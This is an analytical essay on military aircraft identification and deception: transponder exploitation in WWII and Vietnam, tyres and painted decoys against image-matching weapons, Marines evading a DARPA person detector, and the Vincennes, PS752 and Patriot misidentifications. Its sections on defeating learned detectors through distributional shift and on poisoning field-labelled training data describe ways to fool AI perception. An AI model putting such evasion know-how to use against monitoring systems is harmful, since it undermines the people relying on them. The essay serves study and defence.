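
A reply can show where an aircraft is as well as whose it is. A directional aerial shows where the reply comes from, and the delay gives the distance:

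*r* = *c*(*t* − *t*₀)/2

Here *c* is the speed of light, *t* is the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, and *t*₀ is the time the transponder takes to respond. The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. If *t* − *t*₀ is 200 microseconds, the aircraft is 30 kilometres away.

The reply is also easier to pick up than a radar echo. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back. A transponder transmits its own signal, so the reply spreads out only on the way back and weakens with the square of distance. Doubling the distance cuts an echo to a sixteenth of its strength, but a reply only to a quarter.

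An earlier British device, Serrate, picked up the radar transmissions of German night fighters but showed only their direction, so crews needed their own radar for the final approach. Perfectos gave both direction and distance without a radar.

To build such a device, engineers must know the frequency and form of a challenge that the enemy transponder accepts. They can learn these by examining a transponder salvaged from a wreck or by recording the signals between enemy radars and aircraft. It is less clear how much British engineers relied on each source. They had a head start because they had developed Perfectos from equipment that Allied night fighters used to find German aircraft over Britain.

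German night-fighter losses rose quickly in late 1944, and commanders soon suspected Erstling and told pilots to keep it off until they approached their own airfields, where the anti-aircraft guns needed its reply to recognise them. Tired crews often forgot to switch it back on. Friendly-fire incidents increased, and gun crews became reluctant to shoot. The British device had only located aircraft, but the German response to it caused false alarms and probably led gun crews to miss threats.

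### Combat Tree over North Vietnam

The American Combat Tree equipment used the same principle in 1972. North Vietnamese MiG fighters carried transponders that showed their position to their own ground controllers. *The Shootdown of Trigger 4* (Harmer and Anderegg, 2001), a US Air Force investigation, explains that a few American F-4 fighters could make these transponders reply. American engineers again needed to know the signals of a particular transponder, from captured equipment or from interception.

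The F-4's radar-guided missiles could hit aircraft the crew could not see, but before Combat Tree, American crews had largely stopped using them that way because they could not tell friend from enemy. Normal IFF cannot solve this problem, since an aircraft that does not reply is only "unknown". Combat Tree detected replies from enemy beacons, which were positive evidence that an aircraft was an enemy.

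On 29 July 1972, only the lead aircraft in the four-aircraft Cadillac flight had Combat Tree. Its crew tracked a group of MiGs by their beacons until the MiGs were about 10 miles (16 kilometres) away, when the radar echo became strong enough for a lock. They then lost that group and locked on to another by radar. A controller on a Navy ship confirmed that it was hostile, and the crew fired two missiles, destroying a MiG they never saw.

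An American F-4 called Trigger 4 went down in the same battle, and some pilots later suspected that Cadillac's leader had hit it by mistake. Harmer and Anderegg synchronised five cockpit recordings, interviewed participants and concluded that a MiG had shot it down. They could not find the leader's radar film, which might have shown what Combat Tree identified. The suspicion was reasonable, because a Combat Tree reply showed that an enemy was in a certain direction but not that the missile's path was clear of friendly aircraft. Crews still had to make sure the path was clear before firing at long range.

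Combat Tree's contribution to American victories is hard to isolate. *How Combat Tree Made the F-4 Phantom II the Deadliest Fighter* (TacAirNet, 2017), an enthusiast's article, credits it with helping two airmen reach five kills each, even after North Vietnam discovered it. But *Making a MiG-Killer* (Hankins, 2019) describes another new source of help in the same months, Project Teaball, which combined radar data with intercepted North Vietnamese communications to warn American pilots where the MiGs were. Between August and October 1972, Air Force F-4s shot down 21 MiGs, 13 of them as a direct result of Teaball's directions.

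Hankins also describes how North Vietnam tried to escape Teaball's tracking. Pilots switched off their IFF, but this cut them off from the ground controllers who had been their main advantage. If they also kept radio silence, they risked being hit by their own surface-to-air missiles. Ground controllers sent radio messages posing as pilots to create "ghost MiGs", but Teaball's operators easily recognised the false calls from differences in the signal.

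In both wars, the side whose transponders had become a danger had to choose between revealing its aircraft and making them harder for its own defences to recognise. Encryption partly solves this problem. A modern transponder can ignore a challenge that lacks the current key, so an enemy cannot trigger a reply just by copying the form of the signal. But when the transponder replies to its own side, others may still detect the transmission.

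### Tyres on Russian bombers

In August 2023, satellite pictures showed unusual coverings on bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles (480 kilometres) from Ukraine. Later pictures showed that the coverings were tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* identified at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres on top. In October 2024, DroneXL (2024), citing the Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, a base in the Arctic.

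Here the attacking weapon, rather than the air defence, carries the equipment that has to identify an aircraft. The War Zone's explanation concerned Neptune, a Ukrainian missile recently adapted to hit land targets. According to a Ukrainian official, satellite navigation takes the missile to the right area, where an infrared camera looks for a match with a stored picture. A missile of this type will generally abandon the attack if it finds no match. Tyres might break up the bomber's infrared outline enough to prevent a match.

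The timing supports this explanation, because the tyres appeared just after news of the adapted missile and not after the repeated earlier attacks on the base by cruder Ukrainian drones. The missile's range weakens it, though. The first land-attack version could reportedly fly about 400 kilometres, so it could not have reached Engels-2 without modification. Ukraine also had Storm Shadow missiles with similar cameras, but its allies did not then allow it to fire them into Russia. If the tyres were a defence against image matching, they were probably a precaution against a weapon that could not yet reach the base.

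The most frequently quoted support for the theory came from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, the American headquarters for operations in the Middle East. She spoke at CSIS, a Washington research institute, on 13 September 2024. The transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), records her "classic unclassified example" of a plane seen from above. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

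The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* went too far in treating this as official confirmation of Russia's purpose. Moore was arguing that armed forces need to retrain their models faster, and used the tyres as an example of a change in what the enemy looks like. In this passage she named no country or weapon and gave no test results. Her remark is informed testimony that tyres can confuse some models, but it does not establish why Russian crews put them on aircraft.

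She was also talking about learned models, whereas The War Zone's theory concerns a camera that compares its view with a stored picture. An unusual outline might defeat either. The operator of an image-matching missile might then need only a new reference picture showing the tyres, while a learned detector would probably need retraining.

PBS reported in 2025 that experts considered two explanations for the tyres laid on aircraft, that they hindered automatic targeting by breaking up the aircraft's silhouette and that they offered physical, if "primitive", protection. Both could be true, and a commander might lay tyres for either reason. However, ground crews have to remove them before each flight, and they would feed any fire that a small drone started.

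Ukraine's raid on several Russian air bases in June 2025 did not settle whether car tyres laid on aircraft can deceive machine-vision identification. The Insider described the aircraft as protected by little more than tyres when cheap drones hit them. According to PBS, satellite pictures showed seven destroyed bombers at the Belaya base. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that the drones targeted the aircraft's weakest points, such as the wings of the Tu-95.

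Yet human operators partly piloted these drones. Ukraine's security service said that AI took over along a planned route if the signal was lost. A person who can see a bomber under some tyres can still steer into it, so the raid is little evidence of how tyres would affect a weapon that must recognise the aircraft by itself. Tyres did not reliably stop small drones from damaging the aircraft, but without a count of hits on covered and uncovered aircraft, nobody can tell whether the tyres reduced the damage.

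A fair test would involve flying the same camera and software past the same aircraft, with and without tyres laid on it, at several heights and times of day. There appears to be no public test of this kind and no confirmed case in which tyres made a weapon miss.

### Painted aircraft that real ones land on

Tyres placed on a real aircraft are supposed to make it unrecognisable. Russian forces have also painted aircraft outlines on the ground, apparently so that a weapon or an analyst will mistake them for real aircraft. Ukrinform's *Russian aircraft, vessels remain vulnerable despite concealment* reports that British intelligence found painted outlines at nine Russian air bases. By April 2024, British officials had identified painted fighters at Kirovskoe airfield in occupied Crimea and at least 12 other bases, according to The Washington Times (2024).

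Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, said in Business Insider's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* that the painted outlines were probably meant to attract one-way attack drones with simple cameras that recognise aircraft shapes. He was inferring Russia's intention, and his comment doesn't show that the outlines deceived any drone.

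British officials judged the painted aircraft outlines a failure because Russian helicopters regularly landed on top of them. This judgement applies most clearly to analysts studying satellite pictures, who can see a helicopter parked across a "fighter", recognise that the fighter is paint, and mark it as false in every later picture. A drone's software may process only one image of the outline, with no helicopter on it, and have no record of earlier pictures, so the paint might still fool a simple detector.

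Better sensors would make such decoys less useful. Paint has no height and casts no shadow, and it may not reproduce an aircraft's heat. The War Zone reports that General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, warned in August 2024 that advanced algorithms would quickly discount a plain inflatable F-35. He said a decoy also has to imitate an aircraft's signature and the normal activity around it.

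### Eight Marines against a person detector

*Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, gives a clearer account of simple disguises defeating a learned detector, in an American trial. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes much of that account. Engineers in a DARPA programme called Squad X were developing a system to detect people approaching a squad in a city. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh, the organisers challenged them to reach the robot carrying the sensor and touch it without being detected.

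Phil Root, a DARPA official, said all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Root recalled that "you could hear them giggling the whole time", so a microphone might have detected the pair in the box.

The account confirms that the disguises had an effect, but it is an official's recollection, not a published experiment. Eight successes in eight independent attempts would suggest a true success rate of at least about 69 per cent, but at least two pairs moved together, so the attempts were not all independent. The account gives no figure for how often the system detected people walking normally that day, so it is impossible to say how much the disguises added. Scharre cautioned that the result did not represent what AI could do in 2023, and it is even weaker evidence about current systems.

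### Deception by unfamiliar appearance

The Marines deceived the detector by showing it something unlike its training pictures. This was a third kind of deception, different from computed patterns and backdoors, because they neither analysed the detector's internals nor tampered with its training. Researchers call such a mismatch between training data and later inputs distributional shift. It often happens by accident, for example when a detector trained on summer images is used in snow, but an adversary can also cause it on purpose.

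As with backdoors, high test accuracy offers little protection. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector finds 95 per cent of people who walk and 10 per cent of people under boxes, and that one person in 1,000 in the test pictures is under a box. Its overall detection rate is:

0.999 × 0.95 + 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.949

The buyer sees a detector that finds about 95 per cent of people. If every attacker then approaches under a box, it finds 10 per cent of them. The rate falls because the attackers have chosen the rare case on which the detector performs worst.

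This kind of deception still needs some preparation, though less than the other two. The Marines had spent six days watching the system's training data being collected, so they had a good idea of what the data lacked. An enemy without that knowledge has to guess which disguises will work, and may not find out until the attack. The disguise must also suit the task. Crawling under a box can work for a soldier, but most changes to a drone's shape add weight or drag, which makes it harder to fly.

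The attacker also cannot be sure how a detector with fixed categories will classify an object it was not trained on, or whether it will classify the object at all. Defenders face the same uncertainty with their own equipment, since the detector may not have been trained on a new friendly drone any more than on an enemy's disguise.

### How quickly a model can learn the disguise

The obvious response is to retrain the model, but someone must first notice the disguise and collect pictures of it. Moore complained at the CSIS event that this takes too long. If it takes six months to retrain a model to handle tyres, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Gregory Allen, who chaired the discussion, cited a colleague's view that models used in Ukraine need to change every week because Russian tactics change that often.

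The race can be put in a simple formula. If the enemy changes its disguise every *T* days and the defender needs *L* days to retrain, the model is up to date for this share of the time:

1 − *L*/*T*, or zero if *L* is at least *T*

If the enemy changes its disguises every week and retraining takes three days, the model is up to date 57 per cent of the time. If retraining takes six months, it is never up to date. This calculation slightly underestimates how often the model is current if the enemy reuses old disguises, and overestimates it if the defender takes days to notice a new one.

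Central Command's answer was to let users label new pictures and retrain models themselves. Moore said that about 100 applicants had offered suitable tools, and that five user groups would test the five finalists the following month without help from the makers. However, anyone who can add labels in the field could also add false ones, by mistake or on purpose. A defence against unfamiliar disguises can therefore make data poisoning easier unless someone checks the new pictures before they reach the model.

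## Airliners taken for attackers: Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176. Both airliners were climbing normally after take-off, but the crews that fired believed they were under attack. Both crews misidentified the aircraft using ordinary radar and IFF data, without a learned classifier, and nobody has shown that an adversary deceived them.

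### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official American inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He had unusually good evidence, because the ship's computers recorded what its Aegis air-defence system measured and which buttons many of the operators pressed. He relied on testimony for the captain and two senior officers, whose console actions could not be recovered.

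The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to keep the other pointed at the boats that books and equipment fell in the control room. Captain Will Rogers had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas airport, which its air force shared with airlines, and intelligence reports had warned of hostile activity over the American holiday weekend. Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airport during a sea battle in April.

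The table gives the recorded position of the airliner and the main events on the ship. Times are in UTC, and a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres.

| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded height (feet) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | Radar detects the aircraft, and the crew labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF reply, and the crew labels the aircraft an F-14 |
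| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of a descent begin soon afterwards |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The crew launches two missiles |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. One officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the aircraft remained labelled as an F-14.

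### A military reply from the wrong place

The airliner's transponder sent the civil Mode 3 code 6760 throughout the flight, and Aegis recorded it correctly. The F-14 label came from a separate IFF control unit, where the identification supervisor saw a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100. Only military aircraft used Mode 2, and intelligence had linked code 1100 to Iranian F-14s.

The control unit displayed IFF replies from a selected area of sky, called the range gate. The supervisor had set the gate when the airliner was leaving Bandar Abbas and kept the aircraft selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but the gate stayed over the airport because an operator had to move it by hand. He was therefore still receiving IFF replies from the airport area after the airliner had left.

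Fogarty concluded that the military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. Such an aircraft would normally be too far away and too low for the ship to receive its signal, but that morning a layer of air near the sea was bending radio signals along the surface, an effect called ducting, which extended their range. This part of the explanation is an inference, because nobody identified the aircraft that replied, but the recordings do confirm that the gate was in the wrong place.

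The crew had received a reply that looked like positive evidence of an enemy, as American crews with Combat Tree had over Vietnam, whereas no reply would have been ambiguous. But the evidence was useful only if the reply came from the aircraft they were tracking.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense report that from that moment the air-warfare team was convinced it faced an F-14. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the outcome would probably have been the same without the reply, because the aircraft would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile". A civil code could not prove the aircraft was civilian, since Iranian military aircraft had used civil codes and flown along civil routes.

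### The reassigned track number

Ships that share an air picture give each aircraft a track number. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, but its number soon became 4131. This change may have misled the crew, according to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway that the political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes in *Machine Failing* (2024). In this reconstruction, a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had entered the same aircraft as 4131, and Aegis automatically adopted that number. The system then gave 4474 to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who asked for 4474 would have received the height and speed of the American aircraft, which would have been descending.

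Fogarty's timeline gives this account some support. At 06:52, one operator selected track 4474 for five seconds and got data for an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 knots that the crew later reported for the airliner, whose recorded speed was about 380. But the airliner was then between about 8,000 and 10,000 feet, so this reading would have made it seem higher, not lower. The reading also came from a different console than the one used by the man who repeatedly reported the descent.

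Fogarty found that two aircraft never held the number 4131 at the same time, and so ruled out a mix-up of that kind, but somebody could still have used the old number. The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* describes a 1992 thesis that drew its data from Fogarty's report and the transcripts of a Senate hearing. If Dotterway's reconstruction comes from this thesis, it reinterprets much the same evidence and does not provide independent confirmation.

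### A climb that the crew reported as a descent

Aegis recorded the airliner climbing continuously. Between 16 and 10 nautical miles from the ship, the airliner rose 1,720 feet, or about 290 feet per mile. As it covered that distance, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed updates to the command team, reported over an internal voice circuit that it was descending. According to Crist, the coordinator reported a loss of about 1,000 feet per mile.

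Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have confused range with height, or called out only ranges, which others took for heights. The reported descent rate fits this explanation well, because someone expecting heights in thousands of feet would hear ranges of 12, 11 and then 10 miles as a loss of 1,000 feet per mile.

Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfilment" as a second explanation. Under stress, a person who is sure what is happening may unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief. The coordinator had no doubt that an F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings, and he feared that the gun battle was distracting his superiors. He spoke whenever the circuit was free and was shouting by the end. The two explanations are compatible, since someone who expects an attack may be more likely to mistake a falling range for a falling height.

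Several crew members recalled a height of 7,800 feet, and one said he couldn't get the figure out of his mind. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Fogarty attributed one supervisor's recollection to this fall, but the fall cannot explain why crew members reported a descent before the launch.

The large screens in front of Rogers did not show height in real time. A small text display on each console gave the correct height, but only one value at a time, with no arrow to show whether the aircraft was climbing. Rogers left these readings to operators who he thought understood them better and kept his own screen on the gunboats. His air-warfare adviser had the correct figure in front of him but repeated the coordinator's report without checking it. The adviser said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them."

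Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The Vincennes crew trusted one another over correct information from the system, which is the opposite of the automation bias that investigators examined among Patriot crews after 2003.

The false account also passed up the chain of command. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said publicly that the aircraft was diving, outside its normal corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour, but Fogarty found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and flying more slowly.

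### What the crew was ready to believe

Recent experience suggested that the aircraft was military. According to the US Department of Defense, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio in the month before the shootdown, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. These figures cover only the aircraft that crews chose to challenge, and more than 1,700 commercial flights a week crossed the area. A crew that judged the odds from its challenges would have badly underestimated the chance that an aircraft was an airliner.

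Other, weaker clues also seemed to suggest an attacker. The flight left 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable that the identification supervisor checked at his console. It was about three nautical miles from the centre of its air corridor, and Rogers thought airliners kept to the middle. The corridor was 20 miles wide at that point, but one of the large screens showed it as a single line, which made an ordinary position look like a deviation.

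The crew also found it suspicious that the aircraft did not answer its warnings. Many of the warnings went out on a military frequency, and some addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", which an airline pilot would not recognise as his own aircraft. Others went out on the civil distress frequency but did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen to that frequency.

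People aboard the Sides interpreted the same flight differently. Two recalled judging it to be an airliner and telling a senior officer, who did not remember hearing this. Their captain decided it was no threat, partly because it was not heading towards his ship and partly because he doubted an F-14's ability to attack ships. The available data therefore allowed another conclusion, but this does not show that his crew was better, because the Sides was 18 nautical miles away and was not fighting gunboats.

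### Human error, or software that set the crew up to fail

Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no punishment. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it and the Secretary of Defense agreed. The investigation still attributed the mistakes mainly to people under stress, because Aegis had worked as designed.

Ding argues that a system can work as designed and still fail its users. He begins with the "waterfall" method, in which a contractor writes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the software in a fixed order. The people who will operate the system have little influence until the tests. Confusing displays can therefore stay in place, problems that operators would have noticed can go undetected, and known problems can be too expensive to fix by then.

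RCA became the main contractor for Aegis in 1969. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of such equipment, told Ding that he had pushed for an indicator of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. His superiors did not add it, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper during combat. Jaffe also recalled that the Navy reviewed the requirements in a single meeting that lasted a few hours.

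Ding supports this with a report from the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, published three weeks after the shootdown. Its staff did their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have shaped the testimony. They found that tests of Aegis were unrealistic. At RCA's land site, nobody could fire missiles, and the version tested differed from the one on ships. In the sea tests, crews could often guess when and from where a simulated threat would come. The report is good evidence of poor testing, but it does not show that better tests would have revealed the problem with the range gate.

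Ding challenges two older theories that each explain part of what happened. According to the first, very complex, tightly connected systems eventually fail in unforeseen ways, and the change of track number might be an example. Ding answers that developers could have foreseen the danger of reusing a number and added an alert. According to the second, safety comes from experienced crews and good habits. A Newsweek report that one officer on the Vincennes was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen fits this theory, but Ding thinks even a well-trained crew could have struggled with the same displays in combat.

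Jaffe's case is strongest for the IFF error. The equipment let an operator select one aircraft while receiving IFF replies from the area around another, without warning him. Better training would have helped, but a gate that followed the selected aircraft would have removed the problem. The case is weaker for the false descent, because the adviser did not look at the correct altitude he already had. An arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending might still have exposed the mistake, especially on the large screens. Jaffe's account is also a recollection from decades later, and nobody has tested whether the arrow would have changed the decision.

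The official report supports Ding's argument more than he acknowledges. He fairly criticises its scope, since it never mentions RCA. But Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing height on the large screens and making the IFF gate follow the selected aircraft, and Crowe asked for a broader redesign of the displays. Investigators recognised faults in the equipment but did not ask how the Navy and its contractor had come to accept them. Aegis was still in service decades later, aboard USS Gettysburg when the cruiser shot down an American jet in 2024.

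Crowe's endorsement gives a different reason to doubt both explanations. If Rogers would have fired at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching without answering, neither the display nor the coordinator's mistake was decisive. The fault would lie with the rules for treating unknown aircraft and the decision to fight close to a busy airport. Crist disagreed at least in part, writing that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The evidence cannot settle whether the mistakes were decisive, because Rogers received all the clues together.

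### Iran's account of Flight 752

Hours before Flight 752 took off, Iran had fired missiles at American positions in Iraq and was expecting a counterstrike. According to World of Aviation, Iran raised its air-defence alert at about 04:00 and required flights to obtain military clearance. Flight 752 received its clearance at 06:10. FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft began its take-off at 06:11 and that the first missile was launched shortly before 06:15.

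For several days, Iran did not accept responsibility. It then admitted that a missile unit had mistaken the airliner for an American missile, as WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) recounts. The unit, part of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, operated a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles.

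Iran's Civil Aviation Organization stated in its *Factual Report* (2020) that the crew failed to realign the system with north after the unit moved to a new position. This added 107 degrees to every direction on the display. Iran's final report in 2021 gave the error as 105 degrees.

The crew then tried to report the target, within 30 seconds of detecting it according to Janes (2020), but recordings indicate that the air-defence coordination centre never received the message. The centre had cleared the flight and might have recognised the mistake. OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors* quotes the Iranian finding that the operator classed the target as a threat and fired without receiving a response, contrary to procedure. The airliner had been broadcasting its transponder data and had done nothing unusual.

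### How a wrong north gives an airliner a false origin

A radar measures an object's direction relative to its own equipment. To place the object on a map, the system needs to know which way the equipment is facing. If that setting is wrong by an angle *e*, every displayed direction is wrong by the same amount:

displayed direction = true direction + *e* (subtract 360 if the result is 360 or more)

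Flight 752 was flying north-west, on a heading of 309 degrees. With an error of 107 degrees, the display would show it flying north-east, on a heading of 56 degrees (309 + 107 − 360). Binnie notes in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* that the Iranian map gives 56 degrees while the text gives 52. The 4-degree difference does not change the general direction.

The aircraft's apparent position rotated too. The airport lay south-east of the unit. If its bearing is taken as 135 degrees for illustration, the display would put the aircraft at 242 degrees, roughly south-west, towards Iraq. An airliner leaving the airport would therefore appear to be coming from the direction in which Iran expected the American attack.

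The rotation leaves distance, height and speed unchanged. An aircraft approaching the unit still appears to approach at the correct rate, so those readings don't reveal the mistake. But its position on the map can be far off. The displacement at distance *r* is 2*r* sin(*e*/2), so an aircraft 10 kilometres away would appear about 16 kilometres from its true position. Even an operator with the flight plan might find no aircraft scheduled to be at the displayed position.

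This differs from the Vincennes case, where the equipment showed the aircraft climbing but the crew believed it was descending. If Iran's account is right, the Tehran operator read his display correctly but the display was wrong. The Tehran crew's expectations still mattered, because a false track from the south-west matched the attack they were waiting for, so they had less reason to question their equipment.

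### Objections from Canada and others

Many of the dead were Canadians or had ties to Canada, and the Canadian government appointed its own forensic team. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) accepts much of the basic sequence. The team judged that the operator had probably failed to align the system and had mistaken the airliner for a threat. It knew of no information contradicting Iran's claim that he fired without approval. CTV News' *Report says fatal Flight 752 crash not planned* (2021) reports the team's conclusion that Iran had not planned the shootdown.

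The main disagreement is about why one operator could make such a mistake and fire. According to the forensic team's factual analysis, a 105-degree error should have been obvious to the unit's immediate command. The Government of Canada says the unit had been deployed and operational for six hours, and four other airliners took off immediately before Flight 752. If the radar was tracking those airliners, they should also have appeared in the wrong part of the sky. The team thought it very likely that the unit had contacted its command several times to identify earlier departures, which would have given both chances to notice the error.

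Iran has also not explained how information reached the unit. In the chapter *Command and Control Failures*, the Canadian team notes that the civil-military coordination centre had civil radar data and flight information for Flight 752. Iran's final report did not show where the missile unit or its immediate command fitted into that network. A failed radio message may be only part of the problem, because the unit may have had no reliable way to receive civil radar and flight data.

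The Canadian team's broadest objection is to Iran's decision to leave the airspace open. Iran put missile units on high alert beside an international airport and did not warn airlines. Its only precaution was to require military clearance before take-off. That clearance could protect Flight 752 only if the missile crew knew about it and could match it to the aircraft on their display.

Neither Iran nor Canada is a neutral source. Iran has the witnesses and equipment, and an interest in limiting the blame to one crew. Canada was seeking reparations and used classified intelligence that outsiders cannot check. Their agreement on the misidentification is therefore stronger evidence than either account alone. The evidence for the misalignment is weaker, because the Canadian team found the claim consistent with the weapon's specifications but could not examine the vehicle.

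Access to the crash site was also a problem. Fox and Van Themsche (2021) say in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* that Canada's Transportation Safety Board accepted an invitation to visit the site. In his message introducing the forensic report, Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, wrote that Iran had bulldozed the site before investigators arrived.

FlightGlobal asks whether an on-time departure would have avoided the danger, or whether the next aircraft in the queue would have faced it instead. The airliner was late, and it began its take-off about four minutes after the missile unit changed its operating mode. Iran's investigators do not appear to have examined the question.

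## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his F-16. Patriot, like Aegis, classified tracks by programmed rules. The Patriot crews acted on wrong classifications, unlike the Vincennes crew, who had overlooked correct readings from their computer.

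Patriot was in Iraq mainly to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, it had no general air-defence role, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar transmissions. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas assigned to Patriot, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (flights by single aircraft) in 30 days. If the system had misidentified one sortie in 4,500 as a missile, it would have shown about as many false missiles as real ones.

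### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer tracks and classifies objects and ranks the threatening ones, but it fires only when an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. The crew can still abort a missile in flight.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces how crews came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among airliners, friendly jets and drones, where misclassification is far more likely. Hawley calls this logic "brittle", meaning it cannot reliably handle unusual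 or ambiguous situations. He also objects that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement once it begins.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to carry out each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but no shootdown, and he thinks this apparent success made the Army complacent. By 2002, the Army had made automatic engagement the default in its guidance, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

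### A Tornado that fitted the description of a missile

Early on 23 March, local time, RAF Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet (5,500 metres). A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They challenged the track by IFF, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen instantly.

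The Ministry of Defence found that the Tornado's flight profile had met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it began its descent. Engineers had based the criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, which made them very broad. A rule that covers so many weapons has to accept wide ranges of speed, height and angle of descent, and some combinations within those ranges also describe a jet coming in to land. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the missiles that Iraq was known to have.

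A correct encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the classification, but the transponder had failed without the crew's knowledge. Ground staff had checked it before engine start, and a British missile unit that routinely checked departing aircraft reported no fault. The board found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded to any challenge during the mission. Procedures existed for aircraft with a failed IFF, but aircrews could use them only if they knew about the failure.

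The Patriot crew had not loaded the unencrypted Mode 1 codes that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though the missing codes may not have mattered much. If a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado could not have replied in Mode 1 either.

The crew also knew little about the surrounding air traffic because they had no data link of their own to supply the wider air picture. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for its return, but this could help only if the crew had enough information to recognise it. The planners who wrote these procedures had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were or how far their missiles could reach.

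The British board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. It concluded that if they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army review, Hawley (2007) puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. He uses this figure to show how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, although the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The British estimate is probably more reliable, because the board had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder.

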